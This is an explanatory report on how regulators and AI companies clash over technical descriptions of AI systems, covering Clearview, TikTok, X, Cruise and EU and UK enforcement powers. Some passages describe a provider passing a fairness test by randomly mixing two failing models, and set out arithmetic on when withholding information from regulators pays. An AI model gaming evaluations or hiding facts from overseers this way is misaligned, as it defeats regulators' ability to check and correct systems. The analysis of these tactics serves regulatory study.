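# How AI companies dispute regulators' accounts of how their systems work

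## What authorities and companies disagree about

Public authorities such as regulators, ministries and prosecutors now bring cases in many countries against companies over AI systems, such as programs that recognise faces, estimate whether a borrower will repay, choose which video to show next or write text. Before an authority can say that a company broke the law, it has to describe what the company's system does. The company often replies that the authority has misunderstood the technology, and sometimes the company is right.

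A technical characterisation is an authority's statement of what a system does, holds or causes, on which a legal finding rests. Each kind of statement needs different proof. An official can show that a program does something, such as compare every uploaded photograph with a store of others, by reading the code or running the program. To show that a company holds something, the official has to find the data. Causes are harder to prove. Whether a feed harms its users' mental health depends on how the same people would have fared on a different feed, which nobody can observe directly.

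Roughly speaking, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation and the UK's version of it apply to a foreign company only if it monitors people in the EU or the UK. Neither law defines monitoring, so someone must decide whether the company's software does it. If it does not, the law does not apply and the case ends, however badly the company treated people's data.

Clearview AI, a company that sells face searches, argues that its technology does not monitor behaviour, as Burt (2026) reports in *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*. The company has appealed against the British Upper Tribunal's ruling in *ICO v Clearview AI Inc* (2025), which uses a hotel camera as a comparison. The camera records the lobby, but nobody ever watches the footage. The judges agreed that the hotel is monitoring people because it makes the recording so that somebody can look at it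 later if needed.

An authority's technical description of a system usually combines a fact about the machine with an interpretation of a legal term, and a company can dispute either. A hotel accused of monitoring people with a camera might say that the camera was off, which is a question of evidence. Or it might accept that the camera was recording but argue that recording without watching is not monitoring, which is a question of law. When an authority combines the fact and the interpretation in one sentence, it is hard for anyone, including a judge on appeal, to see which one the company denies.

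### How the systems work

Facial recognition software compares photographs by finding the face in each one and computing from it a list of numbers, called a face template. Developers train the software on many photographs until pictures of the same person produce similar templates and pictures of different people produce dissimilar ones. When a customer uploads a picture, the software computes its template and scores its similarity to the stored templates, often on a scale where identical templates score 1. The operator sets a match threshold, the score above which the system reports two faces as the same person. A pair that scores 0.65 is a match at a threshold of 0.6 but not at 0.7, so a higher threshold gives fewer false matches but more missed ones. The Upper Tribunal described Clearview's system as storing templates, photographs and web addresses in three separate databases, so whether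 the company "has" somebody's face needs a careful answer.

A credit score expresses the estimated probability that a person will repay a loan. The firm that computes it uses past borrowers' records from when they applied, along with whether they repaid, to estimate how strongly each item in the record is associated with repayment. It then applies the result to new applicants. Many scores use a scale on which a fixed number of points doubles the odds of repayment. If 600 stands for odds of 30 to 1, a repayment probability of about 97 per cent, and every 20 points doubles the odds, then 620 stands for 60 to 1, or about 98 per cent. The lender decides which scores lead to refusal by choosing a cut-off, which it may apply automatically to every applicant, or it may hand borderline cases to staff.

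On a video platform, a recommender system is the software that chooses and orders what each user sees. A typical system estimates how likely a user is to watch each candidate video to the end, like it or share it. It multiplies each estimate by a number the company has chosen for that action, adds up the results and shows the videos with the highest totals first. The estimates are based on engagement signals, meaning behaviour such as watching, liking or scrolling past, and the user's response to the new videos provides more signals. According to *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, a November 2026 press release from the European Commission, the EU's executive arm, the more a TikTok user interacts with one type of content, the more of it the feed recommends. This can happen without any code that mentions sadness or dieting. An engineer can therefore be right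 that the system has no rule for showing sad videos to sad people, even if an official is also right that it shows them such videos.

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, computes which fragment of text is likely to come next, adds one, and repeats. Its output is determined by its weights, which are numbers set in training, and a large model has many billions of them. During training, the developer runs a great deal of text through the model in batches, and after each batch a program adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next fragments more probable. The model still works if the developer then deletes the text. Nobody can look up a person in the weights as they could in a table, but a model sometimes reproduces a passage of its training text word for word, so people disagree about whether the company still holds that passage. Ordinary use does not change the weights.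 The developer changes them through further training, which is slower and less precise than editing the instructions and filters around the model.

### Who knows what

With all four technologies, the company has the code, the records and the engineers, while the authority starts with none of them and must learn how the system works largely from the company. Authorities in other fields also face this problem, known as information asymmetry. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) mentions the inspectors who enter drug factories and the tax officials who demand accounts, but points out that their powers follow from a policy judgement about what firms must do, and that governments have yet to make that judgement for AI. It also warns that AI firms could manipulate what they share, much as financial firms game stress tests.

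A regulator is in the weakest position when a company uses a system only in-house. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), the regulator needs facts such as the system's capabilities and uses to show that the law covers it, but cannot compel the company to disclose those facts until it has shown that the law applies.

A company does not know everything about its own system. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) noted in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that the decisions of neural networks, the type of program that underlies most current AI, are hard to explain. A company may know its code thoroughly and still be unable to say why a particular person got a particular result. The lawyer who drafts its reply to a regulator may know less than the engineers. So a company can give a wrong account without intending to mislead.

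The authority's account may also be wrong. Officials rely on documents that the company wrote for other purposes and on tests of a sample, and they describe systems in everyday words that engineers use more narrowly. A data scientist at a credit bureau who says the bureau makes no decisions about people is probably describing her job as she sees it, and her objection deserves a factual answer.

Court rulings can leave open whether a regulator understood a company's system. In *Information Commissioner v Experian Ltd* (2024), the Upper Tribunal dismissed the UK data protection regulator's appeal after a lower tribunal had mostly sided with Experian, a credit reference company. The appeal mainly concerned transparency, the duty to tell people how a company uses their data. In March 2026, the Court of Rome annulled an Italian data protection order against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. *Why did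 the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026), by the law firm ADVANT Nctm, explains that the court ruled only on jurisdiction and never examined the alleged infringements. The court therefore did not decide whether the authority had understood ChatGPT.

### Seven objections

Company objections come in seven kinds, and a single reply may contain several of them.

A company may deny that its system does what the authority says it does. In November 2026, TikTok said that the Commission's findings "distort our platform's architecture", according to *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules* (Chan, 2026). An official has to work out whether the company is denying a fact or only objecting to the authority's wording.

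Some companies say they do not hold the data at issue, because they never had it, have deleted it, or keep it only in a form the law does not cover, such as biometric templates without the photographs or model weights without the training text. This can be literally true even if someone could still identify a person from what the company keeps.

A company may accept the authority's description of its software but argue that a customer made the decision, for example that the lender refused the loan or the police officer made the identification. The authority then needs evidence about the customer, especially how often the customer departs from what the software suggests.

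A company may argue that the authority's test was flawed. Perhaps the test accounts, which investigators run with scripted behaviour, did not act like real users. Or the test may have used a proxy, such as race guessed from surname and address, that put many people in the wrong group. Even a well-designed test leaves statistical uncertainty because, as *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) stresses, a regulator judges compliance from a finite sample.

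A developer may say that it cannot comply with an order to remove one person's details from a model's weights. It may mean that no known method exists, or that a known method would cost more than it wants to spend. These claims need different evidence.

Companies may object that the authority tested a version of the system they have since replaced. This is often true, because they update these products constantly. The update does not excuse what the old version did, but the authority's order may then describe a product no longer in use.

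Some companies refuse to give authorities access to their code, weights, logs, internal documents or staff, citing trade secrets, security, users' privacy or the limits of the authorities' powers. Authorities can then study the systems only through their inputs and outputs.

Some of these positions are hard to reconcile. A company that refuses an authority inside access and then complains that the authority's outside tests missed something is objecting to a gap it created. Likewise, an authority that never asked for the logs cannot blame the company for a test that the logs would have corrected.

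### The stages of a case

Procedures vary by country and by law, but a contested case usually goes through a request for information, testing, provisional findings, a reply, a decision, an appeal, an order and follow-up.

A request for information asks a company for documents, data or explanations. Companies usually object at this stage that officials may not look inside their systems, or that they do not hold the data, because they are being asked to hand something over. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, the Commission can open formal proceedings if the replies do not satisfy it (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2024). Some companies change course after the request alone. LinkedIn, for example, received one and then announced steps to comply with the Act's rules on targeted advertising, according to the same briefing.

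Testing comes next or happens at the same time. A company may not know that an authority has tested its system from the outside until it reads the results, so it usually can't object to how the authority measured the system until it replies. The authority can hear such objections earlier by agreeing on the method with the company beforehand, but this tells the company what it is about to test.

The authority then sends the company its provisional findings, a written statement of its case, for reply before a final decision. The European Commission calls these preliminary findings. The Cypriot newspaper Politis reports in *Commission Warns Of Possible DSA Sanctions After Findings On Meta And TikTok* that, under the Digital Services Act, the company can review the file, answer in writing and take remedial steps. The company often first denies that the system does what the authority describes,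 in a press statement on the same day. The argument that someone else makes the decisions tends to come in the written reply, where the company has room to explain its contracts and its customers' habits. It is best for the authority to learn of errors in its description at this stage, while it can still correct the text.

Months may pass between the company's reply and the authority's decision. The company goes on updating its product in that time, and this is usually when it argues that the system has since changed. In the decision, the authority sets out its final account of the system and any penalty, which under the Digital Services Act can reach 6 per cent of the company's worldwide annual turnover. On appeal, the company puts its rejected objections to a court or tribunal. Its chances depend partly on how closely the judges re-examine the authority's findings. Appeals can be slow.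 The UK regulator fined Clearview in May 2022, and *Six members of 11KBW in the Court of Appeal on territorial scope* (Crane, 2026) announced in October 2026 that the Court of Appeal was due to hear the company's arguments that week.

An order tells the company what to stop, change or delete. Authorities often issue it together with the decision, but the two sides may not argue about carrying it out until the appeal is over. That is mainly when companies argue that the order cannot be carried out. A company that raises this objection earlier, in its reply, helps the authority, because officials can still reword the order.

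During follow-up, the authority checks whether the company has complied. Under its procedural rules, published on EUR-Lex, the Commission should be able to order large platforms to give access to their databases and algorithms and to explain them. At this stage the company again argues that the system has since changed, now as proof of compliance. Officials who kept the scripts, settings and results of their original tests can repeat those tests on the new version.

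## Getting the information: legal powers, refusals and incentives

Whether a regulator can describe a system accurately depends largely on what information the law lets it demand and whether the company would rather answer than withhold something.

### What the law lets an authority demand

The Digital Services Act gives the Commission its strongest powers over very large online platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 67 allows it to ask for information by simple request or by formal decision. A company can be fined for answering a simple request falsely, but not for ignoring it. If the Commission asks by formal decision, the company can be fined for either. The Commission may also ask others who are likely to have relevant information, including the firms that audit the platform. Article 68 allows it to interview anyone who consents.

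Under Article 69, inspectors and the experts they bring may require explanations of a company's algorithms, IT systems and data handling, and may question key staff, according to Prighter's *Chapter 4 (Art. 49 — 88)*, a copy of the Act's enforcement rules. Article 72, which allows access to databases and algorithms during follow-up, also lets the Commission make the company keep documents it might otherwise delete.

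Article 40 applies even when no case is open. Platforms must give the Commission or the national regulator the data needed to check compliance, and explain the design, logic and testing of their recommender systems. They must also give data to academic researchers approved by a national regulator. A platform can object within 15 days that a researcher's request would expose trade secrets, but it must propose another way to provide suitable data.

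In *Orkem v Commission* (1989), a competition case, the EU Court of Justice held that the Commission may demand facts and documents but may not force a company to admit a breach. So a regulator that asks "Does your feed push harmful videos?" is seeking an admission and will probably get a denial. It can ask for facts instead, such as which signals the ranking code reads and what number multiplies each one.

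The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as large language models. *Article 91*, in the European Commission's online edition of the amended Act, allows the Commission to request a developer's technical documentation and any further information it needs. A lawyer may send the reply, but the developer remains responsible if it is wrong. *Article 92* allows the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the Act, to evaluate the model itself, either when the information is insufficient or to investigate systemic risks.

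The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows evaluators as much access as the developer's own employees have, including to source code, weights and the machines that host the model. The Commission can also make the developer switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do. Otherwise, the developer could read their test questions and work out what they suspect.

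The Commission has been able to use these powers since 2 August 2026. In the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the AI Office calls technical dialogue with developers its "first tool of choice" and keeps formal powers for when dialogue is not enough. Developers whose models were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*.

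Credit scoring and many uses of facial recognition fall under the Act's rules for high-risk systems, which national authorities will mostly enforce. Article 74 of the Act entitles these authorities to a system's documentation and its training and test data. They can get the source code only if they need it to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements, and if tests and documents have proved insufficient. A record of every test that failed to settle the question would therefore help an official justify a request for the code.

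None of this helps much yet, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, postponed the requirements for these systems to 2 December 2027. Until then, an authority has no requirements to assess the systems against, so it cannot justify demanding the source code. Once the requirements apply, if a lender has built its score on another firm's general-purpose model and the authority cannot get the information it needs about that model, it can ask the AI Office. Under the European Commission's *Article 75*, the AI Office has 30 days to supply whatever it considers relevant.

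The July amendment also put the AI Office in charge of AI systems inside very large platforms, and of most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 75a*, the Office can inspect premises, question staff, and order a company to explain its system and retain data. It can use these powers now to enforce the rules that already apply, such as the Act's bans on certain practices.

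The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 covers social media and search services. Section 100 allows Ofcom, the communications regulator, to require a service to provide information, run a test, or let officials watch its algorithms work, remotely and in real time. Ofcom can commission a report from an outside specialist under section 104 and require interviews under section 106. It can also make a company name a senior manager responsible for the reply, who may be prosecuted if the company does not comply.

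Ofcom can do little to make companies with no staff or assets in Britain comply. In October 2025 it fined 4chan, an American message board, £20,000 for not answering its requests for information. 4chan had already sued Ofcom in a US court.

### Outside testing and inside access

An authority without inside access can still test a system from the outside, as the Commission did with TikTok. For example, it might create two test accounts that behave identically, except that one lingers on dieting videos. If their feeds then diverge by more than the feeds of two identical accounts do, the lingering probably caused the difference. This would show how the feed treated those accounts, but not how many real users have the same experience, which the authority could learn from the company's logs.

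| What the authority wants to establish | Outside testing | Inside access |
|---|---|---|
| What the system produces for a given input | Yes, for the inputs it tries | Yes, and it can try many more |
| How often this happens to real users | An estimate at best | Yes, if the logs are complete |
| Which signals affect the result | By changing one input at a time | From the code and settings, although a neural network may stay hard to explain |
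| What data the company holds | Rarely, for example if a model repeats its training text | Yes, if the company discloses every copy |
| What staff knew about a problem | No | From internal documents and interviews |
| Whether the system has changed | Only by repeating the test | From version records |
| Whether the system harms people | Not on its own | Not on its own, although the company's own experiments may help |

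Partial inside access can mislead. In March 2023, Twitter (now X) published much of its ranking code, but not the trained models or the data behind them. Readers could see what kinds of signals the code used but could not reproduce anyone's feed.

Outside tests can also mislead, because the company controls what testers see. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* describes a provider that passes a test by mixing two models that would each fail it. Suppose a rule demands at least 80 per cent accuracy for both men and women. One model is right for 95 per cent of men and 70 per cent of women, and the other is right for 70 per cent of men and 95 per cent of women. If the provider picks one of them at random for each customer, both groups get 82.5 per cent accuracy and the service passes. The paper treats this as a way round the rule, since neither model has improved. The provider could reply that both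 groups do get the required accuracy. The authority can dispute this only if it knows that there are two models.

### X in Paris and Brussels

In January 2025 the cybercrime section of the Paris prosecutor's office received two complaints about X's recommendation algorithm, one from Éric Bothorel, a member of parliament. In July the prosecutors announced a police investigation into whether X had unlawfully altered the working of a data-processing system and extracted data from it.

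X answered publicly on 21 July. It said the authorities wanted its recommendation algorithm and real-time data on all user posts, and that it had refused, as it claimed it had a right to do. It also called two experts biased: David Chavalarias, a mathematician who had helped launch a campaign urging people to leave X, and Maziyar Panahi, an AI researcher who had worked with him. Panahi told Reuters that he had no part in the investigation and that X had named him by mistake.

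X's objection to Chavalarias was reasonable, because a court would want to know that an expert had campaigned against the company he was examining. But that was a reason to ask for a different expert, and X withheld the evidence from everyone. The EU's July 2026 rules on evaluating models let a developer send the Commission reasoned objections to an expert's independence, but give it no right to withhold access in the meantime.

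If X described the French request accurately, it was very broad. To find out whether somebody had changed the ranking, the prosecutors mainly needed the old and new versions of the code, the record of who changed what, and logs for a sample of accounts, and a request limited to these would have been harder to refuse.

On 3 February 2026 the prosecutors searched X's Paris office with the help of Europol, the EU's police agency. They summoned Elon Musk, X's owner, and Linda Yaccarino, its former chief executive, to voluntary interviews on 20 April. By then the investigation also covered Grok, the chatbot built into X, over Holocaust denial and sexual deepfakes. X denied wrongdoing and called the search political. Musk did not attend his interview. Such a search can produce emails and internal documents but may not produce a working copy of a ranking system that runs on servers elsewhere.

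The Commission opened proceedings against X under the Digital Services Act in December 2023 and sent provisional findings in July 2024. In January 2025 it demanded internal documents about X's recommender system and ordered the company to keep records of future changes to it. A year later it opened another investigation, into Grok, after manipulated sexual images appeared on X (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026).

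The Commission did not need to know how X's ranking worked to issue its first fine. On 5 December 2025 it fined X €120 million for three transparency failures. It found that X's blue tick deceived users, because anyone could buy one without X properly checking who they were. It also found that X's public archive of advertisements left out important details, such as who had paid, and that X's terms barred qualified researchers from collecting public data themselves, for example by scraping. Officials could establish most of this from the website, the archive and the terms of service. Questions about how X recommends posts, which needed inside access, were still open two years after the case began.

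Because X banned scraping, it was restricting outside testing as well as inside access. In February 2026 X asked the EU's General Court to annul the decision, alleging a superficial investigation, procedural errors and bias.

### What Cruise left out

X refused openly, so it was clear what was missing. Cruise, the robotaxi company owned by General Motors, answered officials but left out the worst part of a crash. In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car struck her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. The next day Cruise staff played officials a video of the crash, which connection problems interrupted, but did not tell them about the dragging. Cruise also left the dragging out of a written report to the federal road safety agency.

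Three weeks later California suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars. The company eventually paid about $2.1 million in penalties for its incomplete accounts: $112,500 to a state regulator, $1.5 million to the road safety agency, and a $500,000 criminal fine. The suspension did the company far more harm. Cruise stopped driverless operations across the country, its chief executive resigned, and it cut about a quarter of its staff. In December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business, in which it had invested more than $10 billion. The crash itself and the cost of the technology also contributed to that decision.

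### When withholding pays

A company that has no permit to lose may gain by withholding information. Suppose a platform has a worldwide turnover of €10 billion. Under Article 74 of the Digital Services Act (reproduced by Prighter), the maximum fine is 6 per cent of turnover for a breach, or €600 million, and 1 per cent for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, or €100 million. If the Commission has a 50 per cent chance of discovering that the platform withheld something, the expected fine for withholding, at these maximums, is €50 million. Withholding would therefore save the platform money on average if it lowered the chance of a breach finding by more than 50/600, or about 8 percentage points.

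The threshold is the same for companies of any size because turnover cancels out of this calculation. Even if the Commission were certain to discover the omission, the threshold would rise only to about 17 points.

Suppose, for example, that a platform faces a €600 million fine for a breach, and that the Commission would find the breach with a probability of 40 per cent if the platform told it everything. The expected fine is then €240 million. If the platform withholds a damaging document, the probability falls to 10 per cent, but there is a 50 per cent chance that the Commission discovers the omission, obtains the document and fines the platform €100 million for withholding it. Discovery would return the probability of finding the breach to 40 per cent, so the average is 25 per cent. The platform therefore expects to pay €150 million for the breach and €50 million for the omission, which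 is €40 million less than if it had told the Commission everything.

The result changes if the law lets the authority draw an adverse inference, which means treating missing evidence as a sign that the evidence was damaging. If discovery of the withholding raised the probability of a breach finding to 90 per cent, the average probability would be 50 per cent. Withholding would then cost €350 million, and the platform would be better off telling the truth.

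Daily penalties work against open refusals, but the Commission can only charge them for information that it knows is missing. Under Article 76 of the Digital Services Act, it can charge a company up to 5 per cent of average daily turnover for each day that the company fails to supply information demanded by decision. For this platform, the ceiling is about €1.4 million a day, not the €500 million implied by Peers (2026), which mistakenly gives it as 5 per cent of annual turnover per day. At €1.4 million a day, the penalties would reach the €100 million fine for misleading information after 73 days and the maximum fine for a breach after 438 days.

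Actual fines may be well below the maximum, and the threshold depends on the ratio of the withholding fine to the breach fine. If the platform expected a breach fine of €120 million, the amount X was fined, and the full €100 million for withholding, the threshold would be about 42 points. A breach finding can also lead to an order to change the product, which lowers the threshold. If that order would cost the platform another €1 billion, withholding would pay off at about 3 points.

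The EU's newer law, the AI Act, gives developers of general-purpose models a stronger reason to answer. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that developers face fines under Article 101 if they do not answer or give incomplete answers. The ceiling is 3 per cent, the same as for a breach. If withholding has an even chance of being discovered, it then saves a developer money only if it lowers the chance of a breach finding by more than 50 percentage points. The UK's Online Safety Act also sets the same ceiling for withholding information as for other breaches, the greater of £18 million and 10 per cent of worldwide revenue. Ofcom's £20,000 fine against 4chan was tiny by comparison.

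*Incentive Aware AI Regulations* proposes a way for the authority to use what companies privately know about their systems. Each company would pay a fee to enter the market and could recover it only through a licence whose value depended on test results. The authority would set the terms so that a company whose system breaks the rules would expect to lose money and stay out. This assumes that companies know how their systems will perform and weigh the financial consequences. The Cruise case gives reason to doubt this, since it is hard to believe that anyone there weighed the brief discomfort of a meeting against the loss of the permits.

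### Systems that nobody outside has seen

All these powers depend on the authority knowing which company to ask, which is a serious problem with AI systems that companies use only internally. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* argues that the usual order of enforcement fails for these systems. An authority normally establishes that the law covers an activity, then demands information, and then decides whether the company has complied. With an undisclosed system, it cannot complete the first step, because it cannot yet demand the facts that would show that the law applies, such as the computing power used in training.

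The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require developers of advanced AI to hand over code, training data and weights on request. But officials cannot send a request to a developer they do not know about, and the bill's ban on deployment applies only when a system leaves the developer's hands. A company could use a powerful system internally for years, in breach of the bill's duty to take part, and officials might learn of it only from a whistleblower.

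The paper overstates how little outsiders can see. It quotes Anthropic's chief executive on how much of the company's code AI writes, and OpenAI's chief executive on plans for an automated researcher. Companies often boast about their internal systems to investors and recruits, and an official can use these remarks to justify a first question. The remarks are weak evidence, though, because companies may exaggerate, and one with something to hide can stay quiet.

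A more reliable solution is to make companies report the fact that determines jurisdiction. The Digital Services Act requires online platforms to publish their EU user numbers every six months, so that the Commission can see which ones are large enough to fall under the Act's strictest rules. Under the AI Act, a developer has two weeks to tell the Commission once it learns that a model will count among the most advanced. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, requires large developers to register with the state and renew their registration every two years.

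From registration, an authority learns which developers exist, but not what systems they run internally or how capable those systems are. California and New York also ask developers for quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use, but officials don't receive the test data behind them. In the EU, developers must give the Commission a detailed report on a model only when they put it on the market. For a model that stays inside the company, the Commission mainly receives a general description of the company's safety procedures.

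## Facial recognition: whether a system collects data and monitors people

Clearview AI's general counsel, Jack Mulcaire, described the company's system in detail to a British tribunal, and the regulator accepts most of that description. But the two sides have argued for more than four years over whether it counts as monitoring. In Australia, the hardware chain Bunnings had a similar argument with the privacy regulator over the meaning of "collect".

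### Clearview's system, step by step

The First-tier Tribunal, which hears appeals against the UK data protection regulator, set out the steps in 2023, and the Upper Tribunal reproduced them in its judgment.

Programs called crawlers visit public web pages and copy the images they find, with or without faces. They also collect each image's web address, any caption and, if the image comes from social media, a link to the profile with the name and description on it. They do not access password-protected pages. Clearview's own crawlers skip websites that post instructions telling search engines to stay away, but contractors also supply images, and their crawlers ignore such instructions. An official's statement that Clearview respects these instructions would therefore be only partly accurate.

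Another program checks each image for a face. Since 2022 Clearview has discarded images without one. Before that it kept them but did not use them in searches. The software computes a face template for every face and stores similar templates close together to speed up searches, a step called indexing. The photographs are stored on another firm's cloud service. An identifier links each template to its photograph, the web address and profile details, so a match leads to a picture and often to a name.

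In October 2022 the company held more than 20 billion images and was adding an estimated 75 million a day. At that rate the collection would double in about nine months.

A Clearview client, such as a police force, uploads a photograph and gets back up to 120 thumbnails in order of similarity. A green circle marks a very close likeness and an amber one a weaker likeness. If no stored face is similar enough, the client gets no results. The client, not the software, decides whether two pictures show the same person, and can open each photograph and the page it came from. A client can also set an alert for new images that resemble the face. Clearview keeps the uploaded photograph and the date and time of the search, but its employees cannot open the photograph.

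The tribunal relied heavily on Mulcaire, a lawyer, for this account. Companies can be wrong about their own systems even when the error does not help them. In June 2020 Clearview's chief executive estimated that 10 per cent of the images came with data on where they were taken. When the company searched 3 billion of them in January 2022, it found such data for 2 per cent. The difference matters to the legal dispute because a record of where somebody was is a record of behaviour.

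### Who does the monitoring

The UK GDPR covers a foreign company's use of data if that use is "related to" the monitoring of people's behaviour in the UK. Clearview's use could meet this test if Clearview itself monitors people, or if its clients do and its work is closely enough connected with theirs.

On 18 May 2022 the Information Commissioner fined Clearview £7,552,800 and served an enforcement notice. The Commissioner based both on monitoring by Clearview's clients. During the appeal, the Commissioner added a second argument, that Clearview itself monitors people.

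In its October 2023 decision, the First-tier Tribunal reasoned that a description of behaviour will include a verb, so smoking, working somewhere or being in a certain place is behaviour, but height or hair colour is not. The judges found that Clearview's clients monitor people, because they use the search results to learn what suspects have done and where to find them. A single search could count as monitoring. They found that Clearview itself does not monitor people, because computing and indexing templates is "an automated, mathematical exercise" that reveals nothing about what anybody did. But the clients could not do their monitoring without Clearview's database, so Clearview's processing was related to that monitoring.

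The Commissioner won the argument about monitoring but lost the case. The GDPR does not apply to activities outside the scope of EU law, and the UK version kept a similar limit for foreign companies. The judges accepted Mulcaire's evidence, which the Commissioner's lawyers had not challenged, that all of Clearview's current clients did law enforcement or national security work outside the UK and the EU. They concluded that the GDPR therefore did not apply to Clearview's own processing either.

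Three judges of the Upper Tribunal overturned the decision on 6 October 2025. They read the limit as dividing powers between the EU and its member states, so it does not exempt a private company with foreign police forces as clients. They also held that Clearview itself monitors people. In case they were wrong about that, they confirmed that its clients monitor people and that Clearview's processing is related to that monitoring.

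The two tribunals disagreed about Clearview largely because they considered different steps in its process. The First-tier Tribunal looked at the templates and the indexing. The Upper Tribunal started with the crawlers and considered everything the company does before a client uses the system. By then Clearview has gathered pictures and text about a person and arranged them so that a client can find them all with one photograph. The evidence included 93 pages of results for one man. They showed him smoking, performing music at a particular time and place, with the same child over the years, and carrying a handgun in his belt or pocket. They also included police mugshots.

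Clearview's lawyers argued that monitoring means watching, and that nobody at the company can see the data. The judges answered that the GDPR is a response to automated collection on a huge scale and does not require a human observer. The lawyers also argued that gathering and indexing data is not enough without further analysis. The judges agreed that gathering alone would probably not be monitoring, but said that Clearview also analyses, sorts and stores what it gathers so that clients can use it. The lawyers then said that Clearview does not sort its data by behaviour, and the judges replied that anyone who wanted to monitor people's behaviour would sort the data by person. This reply is the most convincing part of the judgment because it explains what the indexing is for.

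The comparison with a hotel camera is weaker because a camera continuously records what people do in one place, while Clearview copies pictures that other people took and posted, perhaps years ago. The First-tier Tribunal had noticed that an alert may mean only that a crawler has just reached an old photograph. The comparison does answer the point that nobody is watching, but it does not show how much of a person's life a collection of old photographs reveals, for which the 93 pages are better evidence.

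But those pages placed the man in Memphis, and the law covers the monitoring of behaviour in the UK. For people in Britain, both tribunals relied on inference. A database of billions of images must include some of them, and each search compares the client's photograph with the whole database. The First-tier Tribunal thought a British person was less likely to appear in the results, because the clients investigate crimes elsewhere, but still found it more likely than not that some monitoring of people in the UK took place. The Upper Tribunal let this finding stand without evidence about any particular person. The Commissioner could have made the finding much stronger by asking a few British volunteers to request their own data from Clearview.

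A broad definition of monitoring might also cover services that nobody thinks of as monitoring. An ordinary search engine gathers pages about people in advance so that others can look them up, and photo apps group pictures by face. The Upper Tribunal's definition is limited to companies that gather and sort data with a view to somebody later profiling a person. The company's purpose is therefore decisive, and code is poor evidence of purpose. The judges found evidence of Clearview's purpose in its "Lunch and Learn" marketing material, which presented the service as a tool for learning about people as well as identifying them. An official with a similar case should ask for the sales presentations along with the technical documents.

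The Commissioner lost one of his four grounds of appeal, which concerned Clearview's most concrete link to Britain, a trial of its service. Between June 2019 and March 2020, a small number of UK clients ran 721 searches in the trial. The penalty notice relied on this trial, but neither the Commissioner's 77-page response to Clearview's appeal nor his lawyers' submissions to the First-tier Tribunal mentioned it. The Upper Tribunal therefore held that the First-tier Tribunal had made no legal error by ignoring it.

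Clearview received permission to appeal in December 2025, according to an update to the ICO's news release *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025). The release's list of findings includes the finding that Clearview's processing is related to monitoring, but not the stronger finding that the company does the monitoring itself.

The Court of Appeal heard the case on 19 to 21 October 2026. *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026) describes Clearview's three grounds, taken from the written argument of Privacy International, a campaign group that supports the Commissioner. Clearview denies that it monitors behaviour and that its processing is related to its clients' monitoring. It also says that in any case the law does not reach services to foreign states. If the court finds that Clearview monitors people itself, the company loses,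 because it does not claim any state's immunity for its own activities.

The court does not appear to have ruled by early December 2026, four and a half years after the fine. If Clearview loses, the case goes back to the First-tier Tribunal, which has not yet considered whether the company broke any data protection rule.

### The same system under other laws

Authorities in other countries have described the same software in different terms, mainly because their laws ask different questions.

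In Canada, the federal privacy commissioner and the commissioners of Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta published a joint report on Clearview in February 2021. Clearview had argued that it had no real connection with Canada and used only public information. The commissioners rejected both arguments and called its practices mass surveillance.

The Australian Information Commissioner ruled against Clearview AI in October 2021. On appeal in 2023, the Administrative Appeals Tribunal found that Clearview carried on business in Australia because it repeatedly copied images from servers there. The Dutch data protection authority, which applies the EU's GDPR, announced a €30.5 million fine against the company in September 2024. Clearview replied that it had no office or customers in the EU and that the decision was unlawful, but it did not file an objection.

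| Country | What brought Clearview under the law | How the decision described the system |
|---|---|---|
| UK (Upper Tribunal, 2025) | Monitoring people's behaviour in the UK, or processing data in connection with it | Gathers data about people's lives and files it by person for clients to search |
| Netherlands (2024) | Processing data in connection with monitoring people in the Netherlands | A database of faces scraped from the web, each converted into a unique biometric code |
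| Australia (2023) | Carrying on business in Australia | Copies images from Australian servers and uses them for automated identification |
| Canada (2021) | A real and substantial connection with Canada | Mass collection of biometric data without consent, amounting to surveillance |

These descriptions do not contradict each other. The Australian tribunal needed only the first step of the pipeline to show that the law applied, so it never had to decide whether anyone was monitoring people. The facts carry over from one country to the next better than the conclusions do. Officials can compare what a company told each authority and look for differences, but they need to gather this material early. Privacy International gave the Upper Tribunal the Greek, Austrian and Dutch decisions on Clearview, and the judges put them aside because new evidence did not belong in an appeal on the law.

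### Bunnings and the four milliseconds

Clearview builds up a permanent collection. Bunnings deleted almost every face at once, and argued that it had therefore never collected them.

Between November 2018 and November 2021, Bunnings ran facial recognition in 63 stores in Victoria and New South Wales. It probably captured the faces of hundreds of thousands of people, according to *Bunnings determination*, a summary by the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner. Bunnings wanted to recognise people it had linked to theft, violence or threats. iTnews' *Bunnings facial recognition privacy breach ruling partially reversed* reports that the company's database held still images of hundreds of them, and that their facial templates were stored on servers in the stores.

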